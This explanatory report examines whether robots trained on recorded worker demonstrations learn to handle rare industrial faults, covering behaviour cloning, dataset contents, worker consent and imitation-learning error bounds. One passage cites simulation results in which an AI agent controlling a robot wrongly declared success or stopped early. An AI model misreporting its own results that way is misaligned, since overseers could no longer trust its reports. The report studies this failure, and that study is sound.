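# Do robots trained on worker demonstrations learn to handle rare industrial failures?

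## How robots learn from recorded work

In learning from demonstration, a person does a job while cameras and other sensors record it, and a computer fits a program to the recordings so that a robot can repeat the job on its own. Manufacturers like this approach because engineers do not have to program every movement by hand.

Suppose a worker spends nearly her whole shift taking metal brackets from a vibrating feeder and loading them into a press, using the same few movements. One afternoon the feeder sounds rougher than usual. She stops, lifts the lid, finds a bracket from the wrong batch wedged in the track, checks the last dozen pressed parts for damage and restarts the machine. Her head-mounted camera has recorded weeks of loading but only a few minutes of dealing with the fault. A robot trained on the footage may well learn to load brackets, but it is much less clear whether it would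 learn anything useful about the rough noise, the wrong bracket or the suspect parts. That depends first on what the recordings contain and how the training procedure uses them.

### Copying the demonstrator

Training produces a policy, a program that takes in what the robot senses and outputs its next movements. The policy learns from demonstrations, which engineers store as episodes, each covering one attempt at the task. An episode is a series of moments, often about thirty per second. Each moment pairs an observation (the camera images and the positions of the robot's joints) with an action (where the arm and gripper went next).

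The most direct way to turn these pairs into a policy is behaviour cloning, which trains the policy to predict the action the demonstrator took in each recorded situation. A common form of it minimises this quantity, the loss:

$$L(\theta)=\frac{1}{N}\sum_{t=1}^{N}\sum_{k=0}^{H-1}\left\lVert \hat a_{t+k}-a_{t+k}\right\rVert^{2},\qquad (\hat a_t,\dots,\hat a_{t+H-1})=\pi_\theta(o_t)$$

Here $o_t$ is the observation at moment $t$, $a_t$ is what the person did, and $\pi_\theta$ is the policy, whose behaviour depends on a large set of adjustable numbers $\theta$. At each of the $N$ recorded moments, the policy outputs its next $H$ actions. The formula squares the distance between each of these actions and the one the person took, adds up the squares, and averages over all the moments. Training adjusts $\theta$ to make this average as small as possible. If the person closed the gripper to 20 millimetres,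 the penalty is 9 when the policy predicts 23 and 36 when it predicts 26.

The formula does not include the outcome of the task or the person's reason for moving. A policy scores well if it moves as the person moved, even if the gripper is holding the wrong bracket.

Squaring the distance also leads a policy to average conflicting demonstrations. If half the demonstrators go left around an obstacle and half go right, the prediction with the lowest loss runs straight into it. Many newer policies therefore use a diffusion model, which learns to turn random noise into one plausible demonstrated movement instead of an average of several. Consistent demonstrations are still easier to copy. *HubEgo-100K* (Amirian, Sprecher and colleagues, 2026) cites an earlier experiment, robomimic, in which 300 demonstrations from six operators of mixed skill produced a less successful policy than 200 from one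 experienced operator. Pooling data across many tasks can overcome this, but data collectors working on a single task have a reason to prefer smooth, uniform runs.

Policies predict a short run of movements, the $H$ in the formula, partly because computing takes time. A fast version of GR00T 2, a robot model that the chip company NVIDIA announced in November 2026, takes about 124 milliseconds per prediction, according to Yi Yuqin (易玉琴, 2026), in *英伟达的夏天，具身模型公司的冬天？* ("NVIDIA's summer, a winter for robot-model companies?"). While the robot carries out a run, it acts on a slightly old picture. Gao, Gautam and colleagues (2026), in *Physical AI*, note that designers must therefore decide when a new observation should override the movements under way. A robot that drifts off the demonstrated path also meets situations missing from its training data, a mismatch known as distribution shift, and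 its errors can then compound.

### What the recordings hold

Demonstrations come mainly from teleoperation, from devices that a person holds or wears, and from head-mounted cameras. In *Data Pyramid for Embodied Manipulation*, Ye, Fu and colleagues (2026) describe a trade-off among these sources, in which recordings closer to what a robot can execute are harder to collect in bulk. Prices in China fit this pattern. In *一小时10元，她把自己卖给机器人* ("Ten yuan an hour: she sold herself to the robots"), Yi (2026) put teleoperated data at roughly 500 to 1,000 yuan an hour and data from portable devices at 100 to 300.

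In teleoperation, a person steers the robot itself, for instance with virtual-reality controllers or by moving a small replica arm whose movements the robot copies. The recording holds the robot's camera views, its joint positions and usually its commands, so the same robot can carry out the recorded actions. Data from other sensors is uncommon. Of the 44 robot datasets that Ye and colleagues compare, ten include force or torque, nine include touch and two include sound. None lists smell or the operator's reasons. One project, GazeAct, came closer to recording attention by storing where the operator was looking on the robot's display across 12,000 demonstrations.

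Remote operators can also feel a part catch only if their equipment passes forces back to the hand, which some systems don't do. Without that feedback, operators cannot use habits that depend on feel, so those habits may never appear in teleoperated demonstrations.

Hand-held devices let people record demonstrations without a robot. The best-known design, the Universal Manipulation Interface (UMI), is a portable gripper with a camera mounted near the wrist. Software calculates the gripper's path through space, which is recorded along with the gripper's opening and the images. Engineers then translate the path into joint commands for a particular robot. The person can work in a real kitchen or workshop, and the newer devices record contact better than most teleoperated datasets do. In the same survey, 11 of the 21 UMI-style collections include touch or force. However, these devices don't record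 the robot's own joint readings, and tracking can fail when something blocks the camera or the hand moves fast. Sensor gloves let wearers use their own fingers but are less reliable for delicate work. Ye and colleagues describe how soft touch sensors respond to the bending of the hand as well as to contact, so that light touches register late or not at all.

Video from head cameras is the easiest to gather but the furthest from robot commands. It shows hands, tools and materials, and software has to reconstruct the hand movements before a robot can imitate them directly. Gao and colleagues observe that an image can reveal an object's shape but leave uncertainty about its mass, its friction and even whether something is touching it. *In the Race for Robot Training Data* (Shao, 2026) reports that developers also ask for wrist cameras, because a head camera can miss the exact moment when a hand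 meets an object. Yi gives the example of a sewing-machine operator who judges by fingertip whether the cloth is aligned and the stitches are drifting, so video captures her corrections but very little of what prompted them.

HubEgo-100K, the dataset that Amirian and colleagues released in November 2026, shows how much information is lost between the workplace and the training set. It contains 10,124 hours of skilled work that 12,227 people filmed with phones on their heads, 83 per cent of it in workplaces, though manufacturing and assembly account for only 5.4 per cent. It also includes readings from the phones' motion sensors. To protect privacy, the developers removed all audio, other people's faces and private text, including text on documents and screens. They also cut stretches in which the hands were out of view or were not doing the named task. These choices are sensible for teaching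 hand movements, but in the feeder example they would remove the rough noise and might also remove a fault code on the machine's panel, the conversation with a mechanic and the walk to fetch one.

Large collections of working footage typically lack sound. Amirian and colleagues compare their dataset with a dozen others, and those with sound are mostly research collections of cooking, daily life or guided tasks, the largest of which is 3,670 hours long. Egocentric-10K and Egocentric-100K, which hold about 10,000 and 100,000 hours of factory and manual labour, are listed as containing only colour video.

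Short recordings are a further limit. The median HubEgo episode lasts 4.9 minutes and none runs past 30, so an episode that shows a jam would miss a change of material that caused it an hour earlier. *Practice Makes Precise* (Docca, 2026) describes RoboTTT, an NVIDIA method that lets a policy use a history of images and movements about a thousand times as long as leading policies can. The longer history helps only if the training episodes are long enough to fill it.

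### From broad pretraining to one task

Developers usually build a policy for a new job from an existing one, often a vision-language-action model. This is a large policy, pretrained on images, text and robot data, that takes camera views and a written instruction and outputs movements. NVIDIA's GR00T 1.7, for example, was pretrained on about 32,000 hours of real demonstrations and head-camera video, plus about 8,000 hours of simulation. A customer then fine-tunes the model, a step also called post-training, by continuing its training on a much smaller set of demonstrations of one task on one robot.

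Training on human video requires an intermediate stage, because a robot's hand differs from a person's. *Dexterous Robotic Hands in the Foundation-Model Era* (2026), a survey, describes the stages of one such project, EgoScale. Its developers pretrained a model on 20,854 hours of head-camera video with estimated hand positions. They then trained it on about 50 hours of human recordings from gloves and wrist cameras, arranged to match the robot's own view, and about 4 hours of robot data, and finally on the particular task. The average share of each task that the robot completed rose from 0.30 with 1,000 hours of human video to 0.71 with 20,000.

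*HumanScale* (2026) also found that models pretrained on head-camera video of people outperformed those pretrained on the same amount of real-robot data, especially in situations unlike those in training. The comparison used up to 5,000 hours of each kind of data and the same post-training for every model, but the paper calls its results preliminary. GR00T 2 was pretrained on far more data. Yi reports about 403,000 hours of human video, 10,000 hours from hand-held grippers and 23,500 hours of teleoperation. Unlike the usual vision-language-action model, GR00T 2 predicts future camera images along with the movements, so it can learn from video that contains no robot commands. As NVIDIA increased the human video from none to the full amount, average progress on 72 real-robot tasks rose from 50 to 70 per cent.

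In June 2026 Alan Fern, a robotics professor at Oregon State University, told the magazine Rest of World that the idea of using such data to build robots for arbitrary environments was "just very unproven". The November figures answer part of that doubt, because they show that more human video makes robots better at tasks. However, they measure progress only on the task the tester set, and dealing with a broken machine is a different task.

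GR00T 2 needs few demonstrations to adapt to a new task. On 50 new tasks, the model succeeded 40 per cent of the time with no demonstrations, according to Yi. Docca gives 71 per cent with one demonstration per task and 95 per cent with five, which came to less than three minutes of data. Foxconn is already applying the model to server manufacturing, and Siemens is evaluating it for industrial uses. But three minutes on a production line will usually contain no faults. After such fine-tuning, any ability to handle a fault such as a wedged bracket must therefore come from the pretraining data or from data that someone adds on purpose, such as interventions, in which a person takes over from the robot partway through.

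### The people in the recordings

Much of the new footage comes from ordinary workplaces in India and China. NPR's *These workers help train robots who could one day steal their jobs* (2026) followed three men as they handed out cameras and smart glasses at a factory in Karur, a textile town in southern India. Shoba Kirubakaran, who has worked there for ten years and earns $90 a month, was packing aprons in plastic. It was the third time someone had told her to wear a camera, but she learned only from the reporter that the recordings would train robots.

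Consent practices vary. In Newslaundry's *Bengaluru market vendors hired to train AI robots that could replace them* (2026), a tailor said the company had explained the purpose of the recordings, including the chance that a robot might one day take over her work. The HubEgo contributors agreed to let their recordings be used to train AI and robots. DW's *India's workers train AI that may replace them* (2026) reports that thousands of Indian factory workers wear cameras that record their work for AI training. Consent is primarily an ethical matter, but it also affects what robots can learn from the data. For example, a packer who doesn't know that a robot will learn from her has no reason to explain why she set an apron aside.

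Near Karur's factories, the data company Objectways has staff record themselves working with hand-held claws that stand in for a robot's grippers. One man was screwing lids on and off bottles of many shapes. An employee told NPR that staff repeat the job about 100 times before feeding the data to a robot. Nothing in the account suggests that the man also worked with cracked lids or stripped threads.

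China is recording work on a larger scale. SiliconANGLE's *China is employing armies of human ‘cyber laborers’ to train humanoid robots* (2026) describes dozens of training centres set up by local governments, including one where young workers spend their days wearing virtual-reality headsets and exoskeletons. The retailer JD.com plans to collect 10 million hours of data in two years and eventually to involve 100,000 employees and 500,000 outside workers. Two data suppliers in Guangdong told Rest of World that they had placed head cameras and wrist sensors in dozens of electronics and packaging factories. Some factory owners hesitate because they expect the equipment to slow the production line.

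At the garment factory where the sewing-machine operator works, management offered an extra 10 yuan an hour for wearing a camera through a normal shift. Crowdsourcing platforms are more selective. Yi tried one that pays only for footage its reviewers approve, and filmed about half an hour of chores such as wiping a table. The platform accepted a little over 20 minutes of it and paid less than 10 yuan. Its reasons for rejecting footage include a blocked lens, irregular movements and an unfinished task. A worker who stopped to clear a jam could have footage rejected for the last two reasons.

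## What it takes to handle a rare failure

Robotics papers use the word "failure" for very different things. *Oops, I Did It Again (But I Know It)* (2026), a paper on robots that work alongside people, lists overheating motors, hidden objects, slipping grips and plans that break down. Under such a broad definition, a robot that picks up a bracket it dropped and a robot that discovers that the feeder holds the wrong bracket have both "recovered from failure". Training could easily produce the first ability without the second, so they need separate names.

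### Slips, faults and judgment calls

A slip is a small error within the task, such as missing a grasp or dropping a bracket, that the robot can correct by trying again. A fault is a problem with the machine, material, tool or surroundings that retrying does not fix, such as a bracket wedged in the feeder.

A judgment call is a choice among continuing, adjusting, stopping and calling for help when no written rule settles it. Many faults don't require one because the manual gives the remedy, though slips occasionally do. For example, if a gripper misses four times in a row, its pad may be worn, and someone has to decide whether to carry on.

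Research on recovery often covers only the robot's own slips. *LIBERO-RECOVER* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) builds a simulated test from 2,178 situations in which robot policies had gone wrong. It defines a failure as a situation where the robot's own action caused the problem, the task is unfinished, and carrying on as before will not finish it, but some further sequence of actions can. This definition excludes a jam that starts while the robot is waiting and a part that the robot ought to scrap.

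The test has four levels: repeating the action, adapting it to a slightly changed scene, restoring an object the robot has disturbed, and clearing away something else that now blocks the task. On the largest set of tasks, six policies succeeded in 11 to 39 per cent of cases at the first level and in none at the fourth. Newer policies may do better, since those tested include GR00T N1.5, an older version of NVIDIA's robot model. But even a perfect score would be weak evidence that a policy can handle faults the robot did not cause.

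*When Should a Failing Robot Ask?* (2026) goes somewhat further, testing cases where the target object is missing or the container is closed or full. It still omits hardware faults and mistaken instructions.

### Rare, costly and new

How rare a failure is depends on whether it is measured per attempt or per day. At a station that drives 5,000 screws a day, a jam that occurs once in 10,000 screws happens about every other day, so it is routine for the operator even though very few attempts include one.

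*FrankenBot* (2025) reports 110 anomalies in 50 trials of a robot doing simple household tasks. About 69 per cent were predictable, mostly misplaced objects and computer vision errors, and 9 per cent were complex, meaning system failures or unsuitable plans. The proportions may be quite different in factories, but a robot could handle most anomalies in a list like this and still fail on the complex ones.

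The harm a failure does also depends on where it happens. *Designing for Error Recovery in Human-Robot Interaction* (2026) considers a robot that grasps a sharp object badly. On most robot arms this does only superficial damage, but in a nuclear glovebox, a sealed enclosure for handling radioactive material, it can tear the robot's protective layer or even breach containment.

Some events are also new. *Human capability to cope with unexpected events* (Paries and Somvang, 2017), a report for Sweden's nuclear safety regulator, distinguishes events nobody had thought of from events people had foreseen but whose frequency, size or cause they had misjudged. For robot training, it also matters whether an event is new to the operators or only to the robot. A wedged bracket may be missing from the training data but familiar to everyone on the shop floor, so someone could record what they know or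 ask them for it. If the event is new to the operators too, no demonstration of it exists, and the robot or a person has to work out what to do.

### Five steps

Handling a failure takes five steps: noticing it, diagnosing it, choosing a response, acting, and confirming that the response worked. The worker at the feeder noticed a rough noise, found the wrong bracket, decided what to do, freed the bracket and restarted the machine to see whether it ran properly. As part of confirming, she also checked the last dozen pressed parts, because the fault could have spoiled them before she heard the noise.

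The steps need not come in that order. She stopped the machine before she knew the cause, and people often act partly to find the cause. Paries and Somvang compare this to a doctor who refines a diagnosis by watching how the patient responds to treatment. They also point out that operators usually aim to understand a situation only well enough to act.

A robot can go wrong at any of these steps. *FORGE* (2026), which examines computer-written repair programs for assemblies of interlocking parts, gives a useful list of errors:

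- intervening in an assembly that has no fault (notice)
- naming the wrong fault or the wrong part (diagnose)
- leaving out a necessary operation, such as unlocking a part first, or taking apart more than the repair requires (choose and act)
- finishing with the assembly only partly restored (confirm)

It is easy to forget that false alarms are errors too. An operator who finds faults everywhere is no use on a production line, so noticing failures also requires recognizing when a machine is healthy and leaving it alone.

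*Diagnose, Correct, and Learn from Manipulation Failures via Visual Symbols* (2025) breaks diagnosis into parts, requiring a model to determine whether the robot completed its task, when and in which subtask it failed, what type of failure it was and why it happened. This works for visible task failures, but it could miss a fault that lets the robot finish while producing a defective part.

When an industrial robot fails, operators usually take the corrective procedure from the manufacturer's manuals, according to *FactoryBench* (2026), a test of how well AI models understand industrial robots. Its developers drew on those manuals for the correct answers, but some of the faults they created, including collisions and misaligned pegs, had no well-defined error code, so robotics experts had to write the procedures for them.

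### When stopping is the right response

A robot that meets a fault it cannot fix should usually stop and call a person. *Safe Embodied AI for Long-horizon Tasks* (Kim, Park and colleagues, 2026) treats this as part of safety, which includes avoiding states where continuing without a person is unsafe or "no longer justifiable".

An operator may be right to stop production even when there is probably nothing wrong. Suppose a stop costs €50 in lost output, and a bad batch that reaches the customer costs €20,000. If stopping would prevent the whole loss, it pays whenever the chance of a bad batch is above 50/20,000, or 1 in 400.

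The robot should still avoid needless stops, because each call takes up someone's time, and people who answer hundreds of false alarms begin to ignore them, which makes the useful stops less effective. When it does stop, the robot should leave the tool and part in a safe state, hold back any work that the fault may have spoiled, and report what prompted the stop, such as an odd torque reading.

Current policies tend to act when they should not. *VLA Policies Do Not Know When Not to Act* (2026) argues that a robot should hold still when it has no instruction, or has one it cannot carry out in its current scene. All six policies it tested acted by default. *The Yes-Man Syndrome* (2026) found a similar tendency in models that turn instructions into plans for robots, and recommends measuring the ability to abstain separately. Neither paper tested broken machinery, but a policy that starts work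 without an instruction seems unlikely to stop at a strange noise.

A robot can also fail by stopping. *Asynchronous Reasoning and Control for Efficient Robot Manipulation* (2026) examined 231 failed episodes in simulation. In 79 per cent of them, the AI agent controlling the robot stopped before its time ran out because it had used up its planning turns, given up or wrongly declared success.

### What a recording of movements can show

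Jens Rasmussen worked at a Danish atomic energy laboratory. His earlier work included designing a reactor control room and studying how technicians traced faults in electronic circuits, according to Surfing Complexity's *From Rasmussen to Moylan* (2026). His *Skills, Rules, and Knowledge* (1983) distinguished three levels of human behaviour, which help to explain what a robot can learn from watching someone.

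Skill-based behaviour is smooth, practised movement that needs no conscious attention. In rule-based behaviour, a person recognises a familiar situation and applies a stored rule learned from experience, colleagues or a manual. Knowledge-based behaviour begins when no rule fits. The person then has to reason from an understanding of how the system works and compare possible plans against the goal.

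Rasmussen illustrates all three with one flowmeter. An operator adjusting the flow uses skill to keep the needle at its mark. If the valve is closed and the needle is not at zero, the operator follows a rule and recalibrates the meter. If the needle is still off after that, the operator has to think about what the liquid is doing, and may suspect a leak.

People find it hard to switch from following rules to reasoning. Rasmussen quotes operators who testified to Congress about the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant. One had interpreted a gauge according to the emergency procedure, so he took a high reading to mean there was too much water in the system. Another described trying to work out which procedure to follow, although nobody had written one for what was happening.

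Recordings suit skill-based behaviour best, provided the sensors capture what guides the worker's hands. They may be better than interviews, since Rasmussen notes that people cannot describe how they control such movements.

Rule-based behaviour is only partly visible in a demonstration. A video may show a worker setting a part aside but may not show the condition for doing so, which could be a scratch, a colour or the feel of the part. Many varied examples could narrow this down if the relevant cue is in the data. Asking the worker is often easier, because people can usually report their rules, and there are structured interview methods for drawing them out.

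Knowledge-based behaviour leaves the fewest traces in a recording. Rasmussen observes that people typically try out plans in their heads, so the recording shows a pause and then the plan they chose, but not the plans they rejected or why. Sometimes a worker does test an idea physically, for example by swapping in a known good part to see whether the problem goes away. A camera can record that test, but not what the worker concluded from it.

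Two fatal crashes of the Boeing 737 MAX show how much can depend on this kind of reasoning. *Framing Automation and Human Error* (van Paassen, Landman and colleagues, 2024) discusses MCAS, the system that pushed the plane's nose down when a sensor indicated that it was close to stalling. In both crashes the sensor was wrong, and MCAS could only follow its rule. A person watching the sensor's signal would have seen it indicate a stall from the start of the flight, while the aircraft accelerated and climbed normally, and would have concluded that the sensor had failed.

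van Paassen and colleagues thought that AI applications at the time worked only at the levels of skills and rules. That no longer holds for AI in general, because today's large models can reason about unfamiliar problems. It remains a fair worry about a policy trained purely by behaviour cloning, whose examples contain movements without the reasoning behind them.

The level a worker uses also depends on experience. A novice may have to reason through a problem that a veteran solves by applying a familiar rule, so the same recorded movement can reflect different levels in different people.

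### A screwdriving station

The following example is invented, but its settings come from a real automatic station that *PyScrew* (West and Deuse, 2025) describes. The station joins two plastic housing parts for an electric vehicle's motor controller. Each screw turns slowly to find its hole, cuts its own thread in the plastic and tightens to 1.4 newton-metres. The station passes the joint if the final torque is between 1.2 and 1.6 newton-metres, the screw has turned no more than 2,000 degrees in total and the torque has risen in the expected pattern.

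In a hypothetical example, an experienced operator does the same job with a hand-held driver while wearing a head camera that records no sound. Four things go wrong during the week.

| Problem | What the operator perceives | What she might do | What the camera records |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dropped screw | A rattle, and a driver that turns without resistance | Find the screw, take a new one and try again | The second attempt, and the fall if it is in view |
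| Stripped thread | Resistance that builds and then gives way | Stop, set the housing aside and watch the next few | A screw that looks normal, then a hand moving the housing |
| Batch of wrong screws | Several screws in a row that bite differently, perhaps with a duller finish | Compare one with a known good screw, check the box, hold back finished housings and call the supervisor | Two screws in her hand, the box and a conversation without words |
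| Driver running hot | Warmth through the grip, a smell and a lower motor note | Change the driver, call maintenance and recheck recent joints | A pause and a change of tool |

A dropped screw is usually just a slip, and with suitable recordings a policy could learn to try again. But if the screw has fallen inside the housing, it is loose metal next to the electronics. Driving another screw would complete the visible task but leave the loose one inside as a fault.

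A stripped thread is a fault in one part, and most workshops would have a rule for it, but it is hard to notice. A camera can easily miss the loss of resistance, while the driver's torque record may show it. In *AURSAD*, Leporowski, Tola and colleagues (2021) recorded a robot driving screws under normal and faulty conditions, then trained software to tell them apart. On a scale from 0 to 1 that penalises both misses and false alarms, their better model scored 0.94 for missing screws but only 0.53 for screws with damaged threads. West and Deuse report later software that distinguishes 25 kinds of error, though some are still much easier to detect than others.

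After a box of the wrong screws turns up, the operator has to judge how many finished housings to hold back, because there is no rule for it. She has to guess when the box arrived and weigh the effort of rechecking against the risk of a loose joint. The video shows how many housings she pulled, but that number is of little use without her estimate of when the box arrived.

The video gives the least evidence of the worker's reasoning when she replaces the hot electric screwdriver. She may have changed it out of habit, because of a maintenance rule, or because she reasoned that a failing motor might tighten screws unevenly. Only the last would give her a reason to recheck recent joints. A policy trained on the video would have data on the tool change but not on the heat, smell or sound that prompted it.

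### Two hard cases

Suppose a screw from a box of the wrong screws fails to catch, and the robot tries another from the same box, which passes. Liu and colleagues measure recovery by completed tasks, so the robot would count as having recovered. Under the definitions used here, it has handled a slip but missed the fault, which is that the box holds the wrong screws.

Experiments by West and Deuse suggest that this could happen easily. In one set of 5,000 screws, they altered conditions for about half, for instance by using worn screws, cracked contact surfaces or oil. Fewer than 14 per cent of all 5,000 failed the station's checks, so at least seven in ten of the altered ones must have passed. In another set of 2,400, they varied the upper housing's plastic and moulding, sometimes using entirely recycled material, and 99.88 per cent passed. Many of those joints may be sound, but the researchers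 caution that the changes could still affect the connection's quality.

A bad batch of screws may show up only across a series of episodes. Suppose 1 screw in 200 normally needs a second try, independently of the others. The chance that three or more of 20 screws need one is then about 1 in 7,500, so an operator who sees this has good reason to check the box, even though each retry was unremarkable on its own. A policy that considers one screw at a time cannot detect this pattern, however well it retries.

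In the other hard case, the robot sees a crack in a housing, stops and calls someone. This is the right response, but it leaves the screw undriven. A dataset that records only whether the robot finished the task would label the episode a failure, and developers who train only on successes would discard it.

Counting every stop as a success would be no better, because a robot also stops when its policy freezes. In the failed simulation episodes described earlier, the robot was idle 39 per cent of the time. Low task success can be misleading too. *VLA Policies Do Not Know When Not to Act* reports that a version of GR00T N1.7, given no instruction, completed the designated task only 6.5 per cent of the time. That low rate could be mistaken for restraint, so the paper recommends also reporting how often the robot completes any task and how often it never starts.

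Whether a stop was correct depends on the condition of the part. A robot should stop for a cracked housing and continue with a sound one, but it can learn that difference from a dataset only if someone who can tell the two apart has labelled the stops.

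## Why copying ordinary work tends to leave failure handling out

There is a fairly simple argument that a robot trained on ordinary work will not learn what to do when the work goes wrong. Skilled workers seldom meet faults, so their recordings contain few examples. Data collectors often discard those examples before training, and training gives little weight to any that remain. Once the robot is running, its own errors take it into situations that no worker encountered. Even where a recording shows a worker dealing with a fault, it may lack the cue she was responding to. Each step is plausible but faces a serious objection.

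### How many faults a recording contains

Suppose a job has one-minute cycles, and one particular fault, such as a wrong bracket wedged in the feeder, happens on average once in 2,000 cycles. Ten hours of recording gives 600 cycles, so the expected number of examples is 600/2,000, or 0.3. If faults strike independently, the chance of recording none at all is

$$\left(1-\frac{1}{2000}\right)^{600}\approx e^{-0.3}\approx 0.74$$

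But machines can fail in many ways. If there are twenty kinds of fault, all equally rare, and each has a 26 per cent chance of appearing in the recordings, about five kinds would appear. Most of those would appear only once, since the chance of recording a given kind twice or more is under 4 per cent.

Each of the other fifteen kinds of fault is rare, but together they occur about once every 135 cycles. A robot trained on those ten hours would therefore encounter a kind of fault missing from its data roughly every two and a quarter hours.

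Ten hours is very little recording time, however. About 100 hours would give a 95 per cent chance of capturing one given fault, and about 200 hours would give the same chance of capturing all twenty. Ten workers with cameras could record 200 hours in less than a week. A collection of 10,000 hours from one station would hold about 300 examples of each fault.

This is a good objection for a manufacturer that records its own line for months. It is weaker for the large collections developers use in pretraining, which cover many workplaces thinly. HubEgo-100K, for instance, averages about 50 minutes per contributor, and a jam in one person's machine may look nothing like a jam in another's.

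The calculation also assumes that faults are independent, which overstates the chance of seeing one if faults cluster. A bad batch of brackets might jam the feeder five times in an afternoon, and the feeder might then run for months without jamming. If the average stays at one fault in 2,000 cycles but faults come in runs of five, the chance that ten hours contain no faults rises from 74 to 94 per cent.

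Examples of failure are probably even scarcer in recordings of experienced operators than in those of novices, because an experienced operator may straighten a crooked bracket before it can jam. In *Action Chunking and Exploratory Data Collection Yield Exponential Improvements in Behavior Cloning*, Zhang, Pfrommer and colleagues (2025) describe a related problem at the scale of single movements, where the small deviations that most endanger a robot copying an expert may never occur while the expert is working well.

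Their remedy is to add random noise to the expert's actions during some demonstrations, so that the recordings show the expert correcting course. They prove that under certain conditions this keeps the robot's errors from growing exponentially, even without further corrections from the expert. Data collectors therefore aren't limited to what happens during a smooth shift. Nudging a worker's hand can produce a misaligned bracket, but to record how the worker handles a box of brackets from the wrong batch, someone has to put those brackets in the feeder.

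### What training does with a rare example

Suppose the ten hours do include one jam, which took the worker a minute and a half to clear. That is 0.25 per cent of the footage. The behaviour-cloning loss averages over all recorded moments, so the jam gets 0.25 per cent of the weight, however much it matters to the factory.

Suppose a jam makes up 0.25 per cent of the training data, and the policy's squared error averages 4 during ordinary loading and 100 during the jam. Loading then contributes 3.99 to the average loss and the jam contributes 0.25. Cutting the loading error by a little over 6 per cent would lower the loss as much as learning to clear the jam perfectly.

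A large neural network may have room to fit both ordinary work and rare failures. The low weight of rare failures matters mainly when the network's capacity or training time is short. However, fitting one recorded jam does not mean the network can handle the next one, in which the bracket sits at a different angle.

In *Beyond the Majority*, Zhu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) measured how success rates change when examples become scarce. They started with ten simulated tasks with 38 to 47 demonstrations each, then made a skewed version in which the most common task kept all 46 of its demonstrations and the rarest kept only five. A policy's success rate at putting a bowl on top of a cabinet fell from 52 per cent with 47 demonstrations to zero with eight. For putting a can of soup in a basket, it fell from 69 per cent with 47 demonstrations to 14 per cent with 11.

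Showing the policy the rare examples more often during training made little difference when Zhu and colleagues tried it at three strengths. Average success was 26.5 per cent without the extra repetition and between 25.1 and 27.1 per cent with it. They put this down to repeated examples adding no variety.

The researchers had more success when they took reaching movements from the common tasks, swapped in the objects from the rare ones, and trained on the result. This improved performance in simulation and on a real robot. They focused on reaching because most of the drop in performance occurred there. The risk of failing to reach the object was about four times as high as with the full dataset, compared with 1.6 times for the rest of the task. Ordinary work could similarly supply parts of a fault response, such as reaching into the feeder or lifting its lid.

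These results are probably optimistic for industrial failures because the tests used rare tasks rather than faults. Each task came with an instruction, such as "Put the wine bottle on the rack", that identified the task for the policy, but a robot gets no instruction saying that its feeder has jammed.

### Which episodes survive

Researchers commonly assume that training data shows people succeeding. *Why Does Action Chunking Improve Behavioral Cloning Performance in Robotic Control?* (Lazzati, Stachowicz and colleagues, 2026) states this assumption explicitly and uses the LIBERO benchmark, which supplies 50 successful human demonstrations for each of its 130 simulated tasks.

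Discarding failures makes sense because a policy trained on botched insertions learns to botch insertions. But the filter also removes episodes in which a worker correctly stops without finishing the job, as at the cracked housing. It keeps those in which a worker drops a screw, picks up another and finishes, so the dataset still includes that slip and its remedy. If half of the wedged-bracket episodes end with the task unfinished, filtering cuts the expected number of examples in ten hours from 0.3 to 0.15 and raises the chance of having none to 86 per cent.

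Developers can generate some of the missing recovery examples. Xue, Lu and colleagues (2025) argue in *RESample* that large robot datasets consist mostly of successes and rarely show recovery. Their method lets a trained policy attempt a task and samples several possible continuations at delicate moments such as grasping. A second network estimates how well the original demonstrations cover each continuation. The method then adds to the training data the continuations that first enter poorly covered situations and later return to well-covered ones.

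Adding at most 20 per cent more data raised success by up to 12 percentage points. On four tasks with a real robot arm, including picking up a block and stacking cups, the average success rate rose from 40 to 56 per cent. So the lack of recovery examples lowers performance, and fixing it can take little extra data.

The method mainly corrects slips. It rejects any continuation that does not return to familiar behaviour, because an irreversible failure is a poor example of recovery. It would therefore reject an episode in which the right response is to scrap the part.

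### How errors compound

The robot's own mistakes also cause distribution shift by putting it in situations the demonstrations did not cover. As Gao and colleagues point out, a low imitation error therefore does not guarantee success once the robot is acting on its own.

Ross and Bagnell (2010), in *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning*, worked out how bad this can get. They considered a task of $T$ steps, each with a penalty from 0 (fine) to 1 (as bad as possible). The worker's expected total penalty is $J(\pi^*)$, and the policy's is $J(\pi)$. The chance that the policy picks a different action from the worker's in the situations the worker meets at step $t$ is $\epsilon_t$, and $\epsilon$ is the average of these chances over the task.

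Until its first mistake, the robot follows the worker's path and pays the same cost. After it, the robot may be somewhere the worker never went, and the training data gives no assurance about what it will do. The derivation assumes the worst, a cost of 1 at that step and every later one. A first mistake at step $t$ therefore adds at most $T-t+1$, and its probability is at most $\epsilon_t$. Adding up over all the steps gives

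$$J(\pi)-J(\pi^*)\;\le\;\sum_{t=1}^{T}\epsilon_t\,(T-t+1)\;\le\;T\sum_{t=1}^{T}\epsilon_t\;=\;T^2\epsilon$$

With one mistake per thousand steps, the limit on added loss is 10 for a 100-step task and 40 for a 200-step task. The limit quadruples because doubling the task's length doubles both the number of chances to make a mistake and the number of steps a mistake can ruin.

This is a worst case, but Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010) note in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning* that the cost does grow with the square of the length in some problems. They also show that it grows only in proportion to length if the expert could take over after any single mistake and finish with at most $u$ in extra cost. The limit is then $uT\epsilon$, which for $u=3$ and the same error rate is 0.3 over 100 steps and 0.6 over 200.

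Here $\epsilon$ has to measure mistakes in the situations the robot itself reaches, so someone must provide the right actions for those situations, which is the purpose of the paper's DAgger algorithm. Also, $u$ is small only for mistakes that an expert could correct quickly, which would include a poor grip on a bracket but not a stripped thread.

Theorists have since disagreed about how much of this is inevitable. *Toward the Fundamental Limits of Imitation Learning* (2020) found that in the worst case, methods that keep asking an expert for help cannot improve on behaviour cloning. If the expert is deterministic, the cloned policy's expected shortfall relative to the expert is at most proportional to $|S|T^2/N$, where $|S|$ is the number of possible situations, $T$ the number of steps in the task and $N$ the number of demonstrations. This limit falls as demonstrations are added. A policy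 that copies the expert wherever it has data goes wrong only in situations it has no data for, which on a production line are disproportionately the rare faults.

In 2024, Foster, Block and Misra showed that the growth in error with episode length can disappear. Their analysis measures how well the policy matches the expert over a whole episode rather than at each step, and it trains the policy with the log-loss, which penalises giving low probability to the action the expert took. Roughly, if a policy has a 98 per cent chance of reproducing the expert's actions throughout an episode, its expected shortfall against the expert is at most 2 per cent of the largest possible shortfall, whether the episode has ten steps or ten thousand.

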